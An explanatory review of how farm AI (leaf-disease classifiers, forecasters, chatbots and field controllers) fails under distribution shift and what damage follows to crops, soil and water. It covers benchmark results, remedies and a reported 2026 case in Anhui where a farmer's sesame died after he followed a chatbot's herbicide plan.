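# When farm AI fails under changed conditions: harm to soils, crops, livestock and ecosystems, and testing before wide use

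## How farm AI works, and how its errors become damage

Farm AI is software that learns from examples to do farming tasks, such as identifying the disease on a leaf, forecasting rain, answering a farmer's question or deciding how much water a field gets. Developers gather training data, such as photographs labelled with a diagnosis or decades of weather and harvest records, and adjust a model until its outputs match the answers they already know. The model learns patterns that help it match those answers, rather than following rules written by hand. Some of these patterns hold only for the camera, soil or seasons in the training data.

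Farms differ from one another and from year to year, so a model is often used in conditions that its training data didn't cover. Its errors then affect an agroecosystem, the living system of crops, livestock, soil, water, pests and wild species on farmed land. Parts of that system can take anywhere from weeks to decades to recover. Meanwhile, governments and lenders are planning for wider use. The World Bank's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Agricultural Transformation* (2025) sets out applications and investment priorities, mainly for low- and middle-income countries, on the condition that AI is used where it adds value.

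### Four kinds of system, and the time to catch a mistake

Some systems recognise things in images, such as a phone app that identifies a disease from a photo of a leaf, or a camera on a spray boom that tells weeds from crop. *The use of artificial intelligence in food and agriculture systems* (Lakshminarayan, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 51 studies for the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office and found that crop disease detection was among the main targets for AI. If a person reads the diagnosis and then decides whether to spray, someone has hours or days to go back to the field and check it.

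Other systems predict rain, yield or the date a crop will flower. *Artificial Intelligence in East African Agriculture*, a review from June 2026, describes tools that combine satellite data, weather stations and old climate records into local forecasts, which farmers use to choose planting dates and varieties. The outcome may be days or months away, and until then the farmer has little to check the forecast against. A published accuracy figure from elsewhere may not help much. When Nedungadi (2026), in *Foundation Models Meet Agriculture*, compared large models pretrained on satellite imagery with conventional ones on seven farm datasets covering yield, growth stage and crop type, the best model changed with the evaluation setting.

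Chatbots and similar services take a question, sometimes with a photograph, and return advice that the farmer carries out. The farmer usually has hours or days to catch an error before acting, but people tend to ask about things they don't know well enough to check. A farmer in Anhui, China, lost a sesame crop after following a chatbot's advice. General-purpose models were also weak at interpreting farm images in late 2025. In *Are vision-language models ready to zero-shot replace supervised classification models in agriculture?* (2025), models that handle both images and text performed significantly worse than supervised classification models across 26 datasets of diseases, pests, weeds and plant species. Stronger models have come out since, so it is unclear how wide the gap is now.

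The last kind of system acts directly on crops, land or animals. A sprayer moving at 15 km/h covers about four metres a second, and each nozzle has to open or stay shut before it has passed over the plant. A virtual fence is a collar that warns an animal with a sound, then an electric pulse, when it nears an invisible boundary, so an error affects the animal within seconds. An irrigation controller follows a policy, which is a rule, often learned, that maps what a system observes to what it does. It works more slowly, so someone who looks at the field the next morning may still catch an error in time.

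These kinds overlap, since a spot sprayer uses a recogniser to control a valve. A farmer using a classifier on a phone has a day to reconsider its result before acting, but there is no time to do so when the same classifier, with the same error rate, controls the nozzles on a sprayer boom.

### Distribution shift and its three forms

Let x stand for what a system observes (pixels, soil moisture, a pest count) and y for the outcome it must predict (sick or healthy, tonnes per hectare, whether a spray works). The training data come from a joint distribution p(x, y), which describes how often each combination of observation and outcome occurs. The farm that uses the system has its own distribution, q(x, y). Distribution shift means that the two differ (q(x, y) ≠ p(x, y)). *Shift Happens* (2021), a paper on correcting classifiers, defines it this way, and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning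 on Graphs* (2025) gives compact definitions of the three forms below. The notation y|x means "y given x".

In covariate shift, the inputs differ between training and use, but the correct label for a given input stays the same: q(x) ≠ p(x), while q(y|x) = p(y|x). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. On a farm, a new camera or darker soil behind the leaves causes the same kind of shift. A diseased leaf should still be labelled diseased, but the model may never have learned to recognize one under those conditions.

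How much this reduces performance depends on the model. The 2026 paper *Towards Robust Deep Learning-based Rumex Obtusifolius Detection from Drone Images* describes how researchers moved detectors of broad-leaved dock, a pasture weed, from one published image collection to drone photographs with a different viewpoint, sensor, vegetation and light. Networks of an older design, retrained in the ordinary way, failed on the drone images. Newer ones, pretrained on very large image collections, reached an F1 score of up to 81%. F1 runs from 0 to 100% and is high only if a detector misses few cases and raises few false alarms. No model did equally well on every flight.

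Prior probability shift, or label shift, is a change in how often each outcome occurs (q(y) ≠ p(y)) while the distribution of inputs for each outcome stays the same (q(x|y) = p(x|y)). For example, a disease may become rare after a dry spring or the arrival of a resistant crop variety, while sick plants look the same as before.

In concept shift, the relation between inputs and outcome changes, so that q(y|x) ≠ p(y|x). For example, a system may use aphid counts to recommend an insecticide that controlled aphids in the training years. After several seasons of spraying, the aphids in the district are resistant. The spray no longer works, even when the aphid count, crop stage and weather are the same as before.

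The first two forms can be partly corrected by reweighting the training data or aligning the old and new images, because part of the relation between x and y has stayed the same. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) makes this point for hospital scans and adds that neither standard transfer methods nor conventional adaptation can guarantee results under concept shift. The same reasoning applies fairly well to farm fields. The three forms are also progressively harder to detect. Comparing new photographs with old ones can reveal a changed camera, and a sudden drop in alarms may mean that a disease has become rare, but resistance may leave no trace in x, so someone has to go back after spraying and count the survivors.

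Conditions on farms often change together, whereas the definitions hold one thing fixed while another changes. A system moved to a new region will probably encounter new soil, different disease frequencies and pests with a different history of spraying, all in its first season.

### Why an unchanged detector can start triggering needless sprays

If a disease becomes rarer, most of a detector's alarms can become false, even if the detector works as well as before and sick plants look the same. A detector's sensitivity is the share of sick plants it flags, and its specificity is the share of healthy plants it doesn't flag. Suppose both are 95%, and the developers test the detector on 10,000 plants, half of them sick. It correctly flags 4,750 of the 5,000 sick plants and wrongly flags 250 of the 5,000 healthy ones, so 95% of its 5,000 alarms are right.

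In a field where 2% of the plants are sick, a detector that flags 95% of sick plants and 5% of healthy ones raises mostly false alarms. Among 10,000 plants, it flags 190 of the 200 sick ones and 490 of the 9,800 healthy ones, so only about 28% of its 680 alarms are right. If every alarm opens a nozzle, about 72% of the sprays hit healthy plants. Overall accuracy is still 95%, so the figure developers usually advertise doesn't reflect this problem.

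Bayes' theorem gives the same result. The odds of disease after an alarm equal the odds before it multiplied by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which here is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. In the first field, odds of 1 to 1 become 19 to 1, or a 95% chance of disease. In the second, odds of 2 to 98 become about 0.39 to 1, or 28%. Reaching 95% in the second field at the same sensitivity would require a specificity of roughly 99.9%.

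Plant pathologists knew well before farm AI that an alarm's reliability depends on how many fields need treatment. Hughes (2008), in *Applications of Information Theory in Plant Disease Management*, examines a Swedish scheme for deciding when to spray oilseed rape against stem rot, a fungal disease. Researchers there had scored about 800 unsprayed fields over ten years on six risk factors, including recent rain and the time since the last rape crop. With the alarm set at 35 risk points, the scheme caught 89% of the fields that needed fungicide and raised no alarm for 77% of those that didn't. If half the fields needed treatment, about 79% of its alarms would be right. But in Uppland, in east-central Sweden, only 16% of crops needed treatment in an average year, so about 42% of alarms would be right. Changing the threshold can't reduce both false alarms and missed fields. Raising it to 50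 points lifts the share of correct alarms in Uppland to 56%, but the scheme then misses two thirds of the fields that need spraying.

A change in the share of plants flagged is a warning sign that is easy to check. In the invented example, the detector flagged 50% of plants in the test and 6.8% in the new field. An operator can work out the true share of diseased plants by subtracting the 5% false-alarm rate from 6.8% and dividing the remaining 1.8 points by 90 (sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate, in points), which gives 2%. The operator can then use that share to correct each prediction by Bayes' theorem, a procedure that *Shift Happens* sets out. All of this assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in the new field as in the test. They may not be, because in a year of little disease the few infections may also be mild and hard to see.

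Often nobody has measured a classifier's error rates under the conditions where it will be used. In *Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan* (2026), a leaf classifier made one error on 772 validation images, an accuracy of 99.87%. Diseased leaves made up 70% of those images. On pictures from another source, it caught 324 of 336 diseased leaves, but that set contained no healthy leaves, so its false-alarm rate outside the original collection is unknown. When few plants are sick, the share of alarms that are false depends heavily on that rate. Even within the original collection, the estimate is imprecise. One false alarm among 233 healthy leaves is compatible with a true rate of about 2.4% (the upper end of a 95% interval). At that rate, with 2% of plants sick, more than half the alarms would be false.

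Imbalanced training data can cause the opposite error. A model trained on thousands of examples of one disease and a handful of another can score well by favouring the common one. *A Data-Centric Review of Plant Disease Datasets* (2026) links severe imbalance to inflated overall accuracy and a high risk of failure in real fields, "especially for rare but critical diseases". This link is conceptual and is not based on a count of failures on farms, though the mechanism is hard to dispute.

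### From a wrong output to a damaged field

What happens next is ordinary agronomy and doesn't depend on whether a person or a program made the mistake.

Nitrogen is the clearest case. Crops take up only so much, and soil holds nitrate weakly, so rain washes the surplus below the roots, a process called nitrate leaching. The nitrate ends up in groundwater, where it can make well water unsafe to drink, or in streams and coastal waters, where it feeds algae whose decay uses up the oxygen that fish need.

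The damage from a pesticide error depends on which product is sprayed and how often. A herbicide meant for another crop can kill the one in the field. A broad-spectrum insecticide kills ladybirds, parasitic wasps and other natural enemies along with the pest, and since pests usually breed faster than their natural enemies, the pest may come back worse a few weeks later. Repeated spraying also selects for resistance, because the pests that survive are the ones that breed. The needless sprays in the previous example therefore waste money and help to produce resistant pests. Resistance in turn causes a concept shift that the detector's developers can't correct from images.

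A disease that the AI misses spreads untreated. Late blight can strip a potato field within a couple of weeks, and its spores spread to neighbouring farms. Some pathogens stay in the soil afterwards, which is why the Swedish scheme counts the years since the last oilseed rape crop.

An irrigation controller can cause damage by applying too much water or too little. Too much water drives the air out of the soil and rots roots, and over years it can raise the water table and bring salt up with it. With too little, the salt that all irrigation water carries builds up around the roots because there isn't enough water to flush it deeper. If the controller keeps drawing more groundwater than rain and rivers replace, the water level in the aquifer (the water-bearing rock or sediment below) falls.

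| Harm | When it shows | Whether it can be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Crop scorched or killed by the wrong herbicide | Within a day for products that burn on contact, one to two weeks for others | This season's crop is lost; the field is usually usable again once residues break down |
| Natural enemies killed | Deaths within a day or so, pest rebound within weeks | Mostly, over weeks to seasons, if untreated land nearby can resupply them |
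| Roots damaged by waterlogging | Days | Partly, if the field drains quickly |
| Missed disease | Days to weeks | Lost yield is gone; some pathogens persist in soil for years |
| Nitrate leaching | Drains and streams after the next heavy rain; deep groundwater after years or decades | Streams partly, once doses fall; groundwater very slowly |
| Pesticide resistance | Several seasons | Sometimes fades when farmers stop using the product, rarely disappears |
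| Soil salinity | Years | Yes, with drainage and plenty of fresh water, at high cost |
| Depleted groundwater | Years to decades | Slowly if at all; where clay layers compact, the lost storage is permanent |

These timings are typical, but they vary considerably with soil and climate. In general, harms that appear within a day are the ones a farmer can notice, trace to the previous day's decision and stop. Nitrate in a deep well or salt in the topsoil builds up through hundreds of decisions over years, and by then the model has probably gone through several versions.

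### How far anyone has measured these harms

The broadest recent attempt to list the risks of farm AI is a June 2026 review, *Identifying systemic risks and mitigation strategies of artificial intelligence in agriculture* (Yuan and Sun, 2026). Yuan and Sun searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science on 10 January 2026 and found 16,710 publications after removing duplicates. They screened titles and abstracts to reach 657, then skimmed introductions and conclusions to reach 168. They read those in full and kept 101, and added 24 more by following citations and making late additions during revision, for a total of 125. They included only research and review articles in English, favoured journals in the core citation indexes and papers with many downloads or citations, and did the sorting by hand.

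The first round of screening excluded papers that covered only technical applications and not wider social and economic effects. With 16,710 titles, some cut was necessary. But researchers report how often a model fails on a new farm in these engineering papers, so excluding them probably removed a good part of the measured evidence.

Yuan and Sun sort the risks into social, technical and ecological, and list three ecological risks. Biodiversity may suffer if AI gives similar farmers in one region the same planting advice, if automated weeding removes useful plants, or if pest control is excessive. AI may harm the climate by speeding the expansion of farming into forest and by using electricity. Wrong recommendations may lead farmers to use too much fertiliser or pesticide, which pollutes soil and water. Yuan and Sun also include nanomaterials, very fine particles used in some newer farm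 products, in this third risk.

The paper presents nearly all of these harms as things that may happen. It gives no amount of nitrogen leached, no count of species lost, and no field sampled before and after an AI system arrived. Its firmest figures are technical: an error rate above 10% for GPS-based yield monitors, and accuracy above 98% for neural networks that may still give wrong advice in a new environment. Its two representative references on pollution are a set of guidelines for AI in rural development and a study that used machine learning to predict how nanoparticles affect soil microbes. The study concerns a material more than a mistake by an AI. In the paper's most vivid case, an irrigation system suddenly delivered too much water and rotted the roots, and farmers could not tell whether a sensor or the algorithm was at fault. The paper gives no source, place or date for this case,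 so it is best read as an illustration.

None of this makes the list wrong. The ways a bad dose can pollute a stream are well established, but evidence is missing on how often AI leads to such pollution, compared with what farmers would have done otherwise. Yuan and Sun point out that farms without precise dosing over-fertilise too. They sensibly advise trying a disease app on plains and in mountains, and on large and small farms, before release, which would catch some failures early. A 2022 proposal goes further and calls for supervised "digital sandboxes" for new farm AI.

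The benefits are not much better documented. Lakshminarayan and colleagues reviewed 51 studies published between 2019 and 2024, most of which report model accuracy but not what happened in the field. Few used randomised trials or similar comparisons, and the reviewers rated those as having a high risk of bias. They also found no routine auditing of systems after deployment, the only stage at which salt, resistance or nitrate in a well would turn up. They recommend such audits as a long-term measure, five to twelve years out.

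## Diagnosing crop disease from leaf photographs

An app that diagnoses crop disease from a leaf photograph uses an image classifier, which computes a score for each class in its training data and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Each class pairs a crop with a disease or with "healthy". During training, developers calculate a loss for each labelled photograph, usually −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. The loss is near zero when p is near one and grows steeply as p approaches zero. An algorithm then adjusts the classifier's weights, often millions of them, in small steps that lower the loss. Most developers start with a network already trained on everyday photographs and adapt it to leaves.

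A classifier can learn to use anything in the picture that goes along with the label, whether or not it is a symptom. If a photographer took all the pictures of blighted leaves on one cloudy afternoon, the grey light predicts blight just as well as the brown spots do, and the classifier may come to depend on either.

### PlantVillage and PlantDoc

PlantVillage, the most studied collection of plant disease photographs, has about 54,300 images of 14 crops in 38 classes. Its photographers worked under controlled conditions, usually with one leaf against a plain background. Classifiers trained and tested on it routinely exceed 99% accuracy.

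*PlantDoc* (Singh, Jain and colleagues, 2019) presents a smaller collection meant to represent conditions outside the laboratory. The team gathered 2,598 images of 13 plant species from the internet and spent about 300 hours labelling them. The images have cluttered backgrounds, overlapping leaves and varied lighting. Many researchers now train a classifier on PlantVillage and test it on PlantDoc to see how it might perform on a farm.

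PlantDoc only roughly represents farm conditions. *A Data-Centric Review of Plant Disease Datasets* notes that some of its images come from laboratories, many have watermarks, and some show fruit or other plant parts instead of leaves. *Description-Guided CLIP Adaptation with Local Evidence Calibration for Few-Shot Plant Disease Recognition* (2026) reports finding copies of the same image in different classes and removing them before testing. Because no classifier can get both copies right, a perfect score on the original collection is impossible. *Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts with Multimodal LLMs for Explainable Plant Disease Diagnosis* (Sapkota, Roumeliotis and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual accuracy of a single classifier on PlantDoc at 60 to 75%, even when its training data included PlantDoc images.

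### Six collections in one benchmark

In *Multi-Crop Leaf Disease Recognition* (October 2026), Nalwanga, Bunda and colleagues combined PlantVillage and PlantDoc with four other public collections, one each from Ghana, Uganda and Tanzania and one of Indian bananas. The combined dataset has 167,427 images of 18 crops in 56 classes. They trained a fairly small standard network (ResNet-18) on 80% of each collection and kept the other 20% for testing.

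The study compared two kinds of classifier. A flat classifier chooses among all crop and disease pairs at once. A hierarchical classifier first identifies the crop and then chooses among that crop's diseases, so once it has identified a leaf as apple, it can't report a grape disease. The table gives the hierarchical classifier's disease F1, averaged so that rare and common classes count equally.

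| Training data | F1 on PlantVillage | F1 on PlantDoc |
|---|---|---|
| PlantVillage only | 99.07% | 12.88% |
| PlantDoc only | 34.08% | 58.09% |
| All six collections | 98.87% | 39.64% |

The PlantVillage model failed on PlantDoc at naming the crop, the step before diagnosing the disease, with an F1 of only 24%. The flat classifier did about as badly, with a disease F1 of 11.46%. With training on all six collections, the hierarchical design added 1.7 to 4.9 points on most test sets. Nalwanga and colleagues conclude that data variety now limits progress more than model design, and they describe the rise from 12.88% to 39.64% as a partial recovery across regions.

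The rise is real, but it doesn't show that the model would succeed in an unseen region. The pooled training data included 80% of PlantDoc's own images, so the model had learned from pictures like those in the test. A model trained on PlantDoc alone scored 58.09%, about 18 points more than the pooled one. PlantDoc makes up only 1.5% of the pool, and a model with 56 classes can name diseases that never occur in PlantDoc. A proper held-out test would involve training the model on five collections and testing it on the sixth.

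The single-crop scores also seem to count classes missing from a collection as zero. The Indian collection contains only bananas, so its overall disease F1 should equal its banana disease F1, but the reported figures are 99.58% and 66.38%. The second is almost exactly two thirds of the first, which would happen if the banana score averages over all six banana classes in the benchmark and two of them, absent from that collection, count as zero. Corn also has six classes, of which PlantDoc contains three and PlantVillage four. Leaving out the absent classes would raise the corn score from 36.30% to about 73% on PlantDoc and from 64.60% to about 97% on PlantVillage. Absent classes may also have lowered the pooled model's overall score on PlantDoc, so it is unclear how much worse it is than the model trained on PlantDoc alone.

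Region is also a doubtful explanation for the gap between the two collections. Nalwanga and colleagues list PlantVillage as American and PlantDoc as Indian, but an Indian team assembled PlantDoc from the internet, and the plants in it could have grown anywhere. The pictures also differ in background, framing, light and camera. Separating the effect of place from that of photography requires experiments that change only one of them.

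### What the classifier responds to

In *TinyCNN* (September 2026), Ho-Lam and Nguyen tried to find out which parts of a picture a failing classifier depends on. They built a network with 193,190 adjustable weights, small enough to run on a cheap phone. It reached 98.88% accuracy on PlantVillage but 13.10% on 252 PlantDoc test images. Two larger networks fell from above 99.6% to between 27% and 29%. Limiting the small network's choices to classes that occur in PlantDoc raised its accuracy to only 17.06%, so most of its errors were confusions among diseases and crops that were in the test.

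Ho-Lam and Nguyen then made heat maps with Grad-CAM, a method that estimates how much each region of an image contributed to the score of the chosen class. In every example they display, more than 80% of the heat fell outside the leaf, including one where the classifier labelled a leaf with early blight as healthy. The share was just as high for some healthy leaves that the classifier labelled correctly, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the classifier used the leaf.

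This supports the idea that the model learned the laboratory setting along with the disease, but the evidence is limited. The researchers chose the examples, trained each network once, and call the ratio a qualitative diagnostic because it depends on how one outlines the leaf. They calculated it only for PlantDoc images, not for PlantVillage, so it isn't clear whether the heat moved off the leaf in the new setting or was never on it.

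*Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset* (2022) trained a model on just eight background pixels from each PlantVillage image. The model could use these pixels to predict the labels even though they contained no leaf, probably because the light or camera settings varied between the sessions in which different diseases were photographed. Cutting out the background doesn't solve this, because the same light fell on the leaf. In earlier work that the study cites, removing the backgrounds lowered accuracy on PlantVillage by less than one percentage point.

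Developers can check before release whether a classifier relies on the background of a photograph. *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection Using EfficientNet-B0* (2026) proposes testing it on the original image, on the leaf alone and on the background alone. If it still identifies diseases correctly from the background alone, its score on ordinary test images is too high to trust. This check would miss a classifier that relies on the lighting on the leaf itself, which developers can detect only by testing on photographs taken elsewhere.

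### Three families of model

Newer kinds of model might depend less on such cues. Mooraj, Pantazopoulos and Suglia (2026), in *AgriPath*, tested this in March 2026 on images of 16 crops and 41 diseases, sorted into laboratory and field photographs. They compared three families:

- Convolutional networks, the conventional choice, which apply small filters across the image to pick out edges, textures and spots.
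- Contrastive vision-language models, which developers pretrain by matching images from the web with their captions. Mooraj and colleagues added a simple classifier on top.
- Generative vision-language models, which take an image and a question and write an answer in words.

The table gives the F1 on field photographs for one of the stronger models in each family, depending on what it learned from.

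| Model | Laboratory images only | Field images only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Tiny (convolutional) | 6.3% | 78.8% | 74.6% |
| CLIP (contrastive) | 11.0% | 77.0% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (generative) | 24.6% | 73.8% | 78.4% |

With laboratory images alone, the generative model did best, but its score of 24.6% is too low to be useful to a farmer. Once training included field images, the three model families scored within about five points of one another. Adding laboratory images to the field images improved the generative model and made the other two slightly worse. At least for these models, the choice of training photographs mattered far more than the choice of model. Qwen2.5-VL came out in 2025, and later models may transfer better to field photographs.

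Generative models can also give answers that aren't valid diagnoses. Before training on the task, the smaller Qwen model gave usable answers to only 21.3% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 94.9% for the larger one. After training, the rate was usually above 99%, but it was 91.8% for the larger model trained only on field images. Almost 40% of the invalid answers were blank. Others named crops that don't exist, such as "icelandic raspberry", or were too vague to act on, such as "tomato_spot". An app can catch all of these by checking the answer against a list of valid labels. That check can't catch a valid label for the wrong disease, which is a worse error because it looks like a normal answer.

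Mooraj and colleagues sorted photographs by how people had taken them, so their results are fairly good evidence that a change in how photographs are taken can by itself make accuracy collapse. But they drew their training and test images at random from the same collections. The scores in the seventies therefore apply to new photographs from familiar sources, and scores would probably be lower on a farm that contributed no images.

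### New farms and new seasons

Classifiers trained on photographs from real fields also lose accuracy on photographs from other fields. Nogami, Kagiwada and Iyatomi (2025), in *Robust Plant Disease Diagnosis with Few Target-Domain Samples*, used 223,073 expert-labelled images of cucumber, tomato and eggplant leaves from 23 fields. They trained on some fields and tested on others. Where a disease was too rare to split by field, they tested on a different season instead. The average F1 was 47.7% for cucumber, 61.5% for tomato and 75.5% for eggplant. In earlier research they cite, which used a similar collection, classifiers scored 98.2% to 99.5% when training and test images came from the same field, and 49.6% to 87.6% when they didn't.

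Splitting images at random into training and test sets can hide this loss completely. Sapkota and colleagues drove a robot along tomato rows in North Carolina and trained classifiers to tell three diseases apart in its images, with accuracies of 96.8% to 99.8%. The robot took a picture every 0.3 to 1.0 seconds, and the researchers split the pictures at random, so the training and test sets probably contain views of the same leaf a moment apart. They acknowledge that this likely inflates the result. All the late blight images also came from one field and those of the other two diseases from another, so a classifier could recognise late blight partly from the look of the field.

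The clearest comparison of year, place and plant variety involves flowers and pods instead of disease. For *Can Synthetic Data Overcome the Generalization Limits* (July 2026), Kamangir, Berlingeri and colleagues photographed cowpeas at two California research sites, Davis and Kearney, in 2022 and 2023. They used the same rover and cameras throughout and trained a detector to draw a box around each flower or pod. They scored it by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100% and is high only if the detector finds most of the objects, raises few false alarms and places its boxes well. When the training data covered both sites, both years and all the genotypes (genetic lines of the crop), the detector scored 76.3% for flowers and 65.1% for pods. The table shows how many points it lost when something in the test was missing from the training data.

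| New in the test | Points lost, flowers | Points lost, pods |
|---|---|---|
| Genotype | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Year | 10.6 to 11.8 | 13.5 to 14.9 |
| Location | 9.0 to 24.6 | 13.8 to 16.9 |
| Year and genotype | 13.2 to 17.7 | 16.7 to 19.2 |
| Location and genotype | 15.5 to 25.7 | 11.3 to 20.1 |

New genotypes hardly affected accuracy as long as the training images included the site and the year. A detector trained at Davis lost 24.6 points on flowers at Kearney, while one trained at Kearney lost only 9.0 at Davis. Some of the loss may come from having fewer training images, since leaving out a site removes a large part of them. The study also covers only two sites and two seasons, and some scores vary by nearly ten points between runs. Even so, accuracy fell considerably from one year to the next with the same camera in the same state. Disease symptoms are often fainter than flowers, so I see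 no reason to expect a disease classifier to be more consistent, although this study can't establish that.

Together with the laboratory and field comparison, this suggests that most of the drop in performance from PlantVillage to PlantDoc comes from how the photographs were taken, and that a new place or season causes a smaller but still serious loss. Developers can detect this smaller loss with little extra effort by keeping whole farms and whole seasons out of training instead of random images.

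### Remedies and their measured gains

The obvious remedy is more varied training data, but the gain depends on what the new images show. In *AgriPath*, adding field photographs to laboratory ones raised the convolutional network's F1 in the field from 6.3% to 74.6%. General farm images without disease labels help much less. *A100* (Das, Afreen and colleagues, 2026) pretrained a network on about 3 million unlabelled farm images, roughly half from Indian fields, and then trained it on PlantDoc. The network reached 64.89% accuracy on PlantDoc, compared with 60.59% without the farm images. On PlantVillage, both versions scored 99.96%.

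A few labelled photographs from the farm can help more. Nogami and colleagues added ten images of each disease from the new fields. Mixing them into the training data raised the average F1 for cucumber from 47.7% to 64.9%. Their own method compares each training image with one example of every disease, and adjusts the network so that images of the same disease get similar internal representations. In 70% of the comparisons, it takes the example from the ten local images, which would otherwise rarely be chosen from among tens of thousands of others.

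With this method, the average rose to 77.2% for cucumber, 78.3% for tomato and 85.2% for eggplant. Grey mould on cucumber rose from 3.8% to 85.4%, but tomato mosaic virus only from 3.6% to 27.1%. The 70% setting scored best in these same experiments, so a new field may gain slightly less. The bigger difficulty is that someone has to find ten cases of a disease on the farm and have an expert label them, which is impossible for a disease that hasn't arrived yet.

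Adding computer-generated images to a small set of local photographs can improve a detector. Kamangir and colleagues rendered 1,000 artificial cowpea images for each task and altered their exposure, noise and compression to resemble real photographs. For flowers at Kearney, a detector trained on ten local photographs alone scored 42.9%. Adding the artificial images raised the score to 56.4%, slightly above the 51.7% of a detector trained on the real images from Davis but still about 20 points below one trained on images from both sites. The method did worse across years. For pods in 2022, training on ten real images and the artificial ones gave a score of at most 35.2%, while a detector trained on the real images from 2023 scored 50.2%.

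A classifier can also abstain when its confidence is low and refer the photograph to a person. The simplest rule is to give a diagnosis only if the highest probability exceeds a threshold. In one example from *AgriPath*, CLIP gave a potato leaf with blight a 45% probability of late blight and 42% of early blight, so a threshold of 60% would have sent the photograph to an expert. In another, a convolutional network gave a probability of about 66% to the wrong disease on a corn leaf with common rust, and that error would have passed the same threshold.

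An app could also run two classifiers and answer only when they agree. Results from Sapkota and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the gain. Their two classifiers had accuracies of about 59% and 64% on PlantDoc and disagreed on 41.7% of the test images. Two different answers can't both be right, so the classifiers must have been right at least 70% of the time when they agreed. That would improve on 64%, but the app would refer about four photographs in ten to someone else. Farmers who use an app because there is no plant pathologist nearby may then get no diagnosis for those photographs.

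### From a wrong diagnosis to the wrong treatment

The harm from a wrong label depends on which diseases the classifier confused. Early blight of potato and tomato is caused by a fungus, and late blight by a water mould, which is not a true fungus. Some products protect against both, but several of the most effective work on only one. A farmer who sprays for early blight when the crop has late blight may pay for a product that does little while the disease spreads. A farmer who makes the opposite mistake may repeatedly apply a late blight product and add to the selection for resistance without controlling the early blight.

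Confusing a virus with a fungal disease also wastes fungicide, since no fungicide cures a virus. The usual response to a virus is to remove infected plants and control the insects that carry it. If the classifier labels a diseased leaf healthy, as the small network did with early blight, the farmer probably does nothing. Labeling healthy leaves diseased leads to needless spraying, and this error becomes the more common one when few plants are sick.

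Some systems now also rate urgency, and the rating can be too high even when the diagnosis is correct. Sapkota and colleagues had two language models assign a risk level to the robot's tomato images. Late blight was the only disease the researchers had marked as urgent, but one model, Qwen, had a share of critical ratings 3.5 to 14.4 percentage points higher than the share of late blight. The other model was within about half a point. The researchers also assigned each disease a crop value of €35,000 or €50,000, but these are preset estimates, not recorded losses.

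The studies of PlantVillage, PlantDoc and the 23 vegetable fields measure whether the label was right, but not how a wrong label affects spraying, surviving disease or yield. The damage is therefore inferred from ordinary agronomy. Mooraj and colleagues list trials with farmers as future work. Such a trial could compare the sprays applied, the disease left and the harvest between plots treated according to the app and plots treated according to a plant pathologist or the farmer's usual judgement. Farmers misdiagnose diseases too, so an app that is often wrong in the field might still improve on their usual judgement.

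## Chatbot advice and the lost sesame crop in Anhui

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which uses the question and the words written so far to compute a probability for each possible next word, picks one and repeats. Many chatbots also search the web and add what they find to the question. Unless the developer builds in a check, nothing in this procedure verifies that a pesticide is safe for a particular crop, so an answer can be fluent, detailed and wrong. In July 2026 a farmer in eastern China followed one such answer and sprayed an entire field of sesame. This is one of the few cases in which a dead crop can be traced to a wrong answer from an AI system.

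### The spraying of 10 July 2026

The press identifies the farmer, a 67-year-old from Chuzhou in Anhui province, only by his surname, Wu. He took his story to Litchi News, a Chinese news service, and the portal 凤凰网 reprinted its report on 3 August as *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026). Wu said he had started using an AI app more than a year earlier and asked it about everything, including when to spray and fertilise. He doubted the answers at first but found them fairly thorough, and in time he followed them completely.

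On 10 July, Wu asked the chatbot how to deal with weeds and insects in his sesame. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Sesame Died Before the Weeds*, he had just asked about weeds in his rice, wanted to treat both sesame problems at once, and said he would spray by drone. The chatbot produced a "complete plan" for 100 mu (about 6.7 hectares) of sesame, with two herbicides and two insecticides. Wu sprayed all 150 mu (10 hectares, or about 25 acres) of his sesame.

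By the next day the weeds were dying, but the sesame was dying faster. Wu asked the chatbot why, and this time it named one of the herbicides, fomesafen, as the cause. The technology site IT之家 put the expected loss at about 150,000 yuan, or 1,000 yuan per mu (*67岁农民大伯误信AI推荐除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎*, 2026). The app's support staff told Litchi News that the software has no knowledge base of its own and combines public information from the internet. They promised to look for the page behind the advice and to register Wu's loss, but the reporter had heard nothing more by publication.

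### Which details have support

Dozens of outlets repeated the story, but nearly all of its details come from the Litchi News report. The table separates what a reporter saw from what people told the press.

| Detail | Basis |
|---|---|
| The plan of 10 July and its four chemicals | A reporter read the conversation in the app |
| A notice that answers may contain errors | The reporter found it in small type at the top of the conversation |
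| Fomesafen is unsafe when sprayed over sesame | A pesticide dealer and a farm technician told the reporter |
| 150 mu dead or dying the next day | Wu's account |
| A loss of about 150,000 yuan | Wu's own estimate |
| Fomesafen killed the crop | Inference from the chemistry and the speed of the damage |
| The name of the chatbot | One social media post |

Diario UNO's *Perdió 25 hectáreas de cultivos en agricultura* is one of the few accounts to mention that no independent investigation has shown fomesafen alone to be responsible, and that the loss is the farmer's own figure, though its headline misstates the 10 hectares as 25. The Star's *AI pest control advice destroys farmer's entire sesame crop* (2026) reports that technicians inspected the field afterwards. An inspection would make the diagnosis firmer, but in the Litchi text the technician only discusses the herbicide in general terms.

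The post that names the chatbot as ByteDance's Doubao is 百姓关注's *农户照搬AI方案致百亩芝麻一夜枯萎* (2026), from the account of a television channel in Guizhou, another province. *Incident 1654* in the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, lists the product and model as not publicly confirmed, which seems right for now. Without that confirmation, nobody outside the company can repeat Wu's question on the same version of the model.

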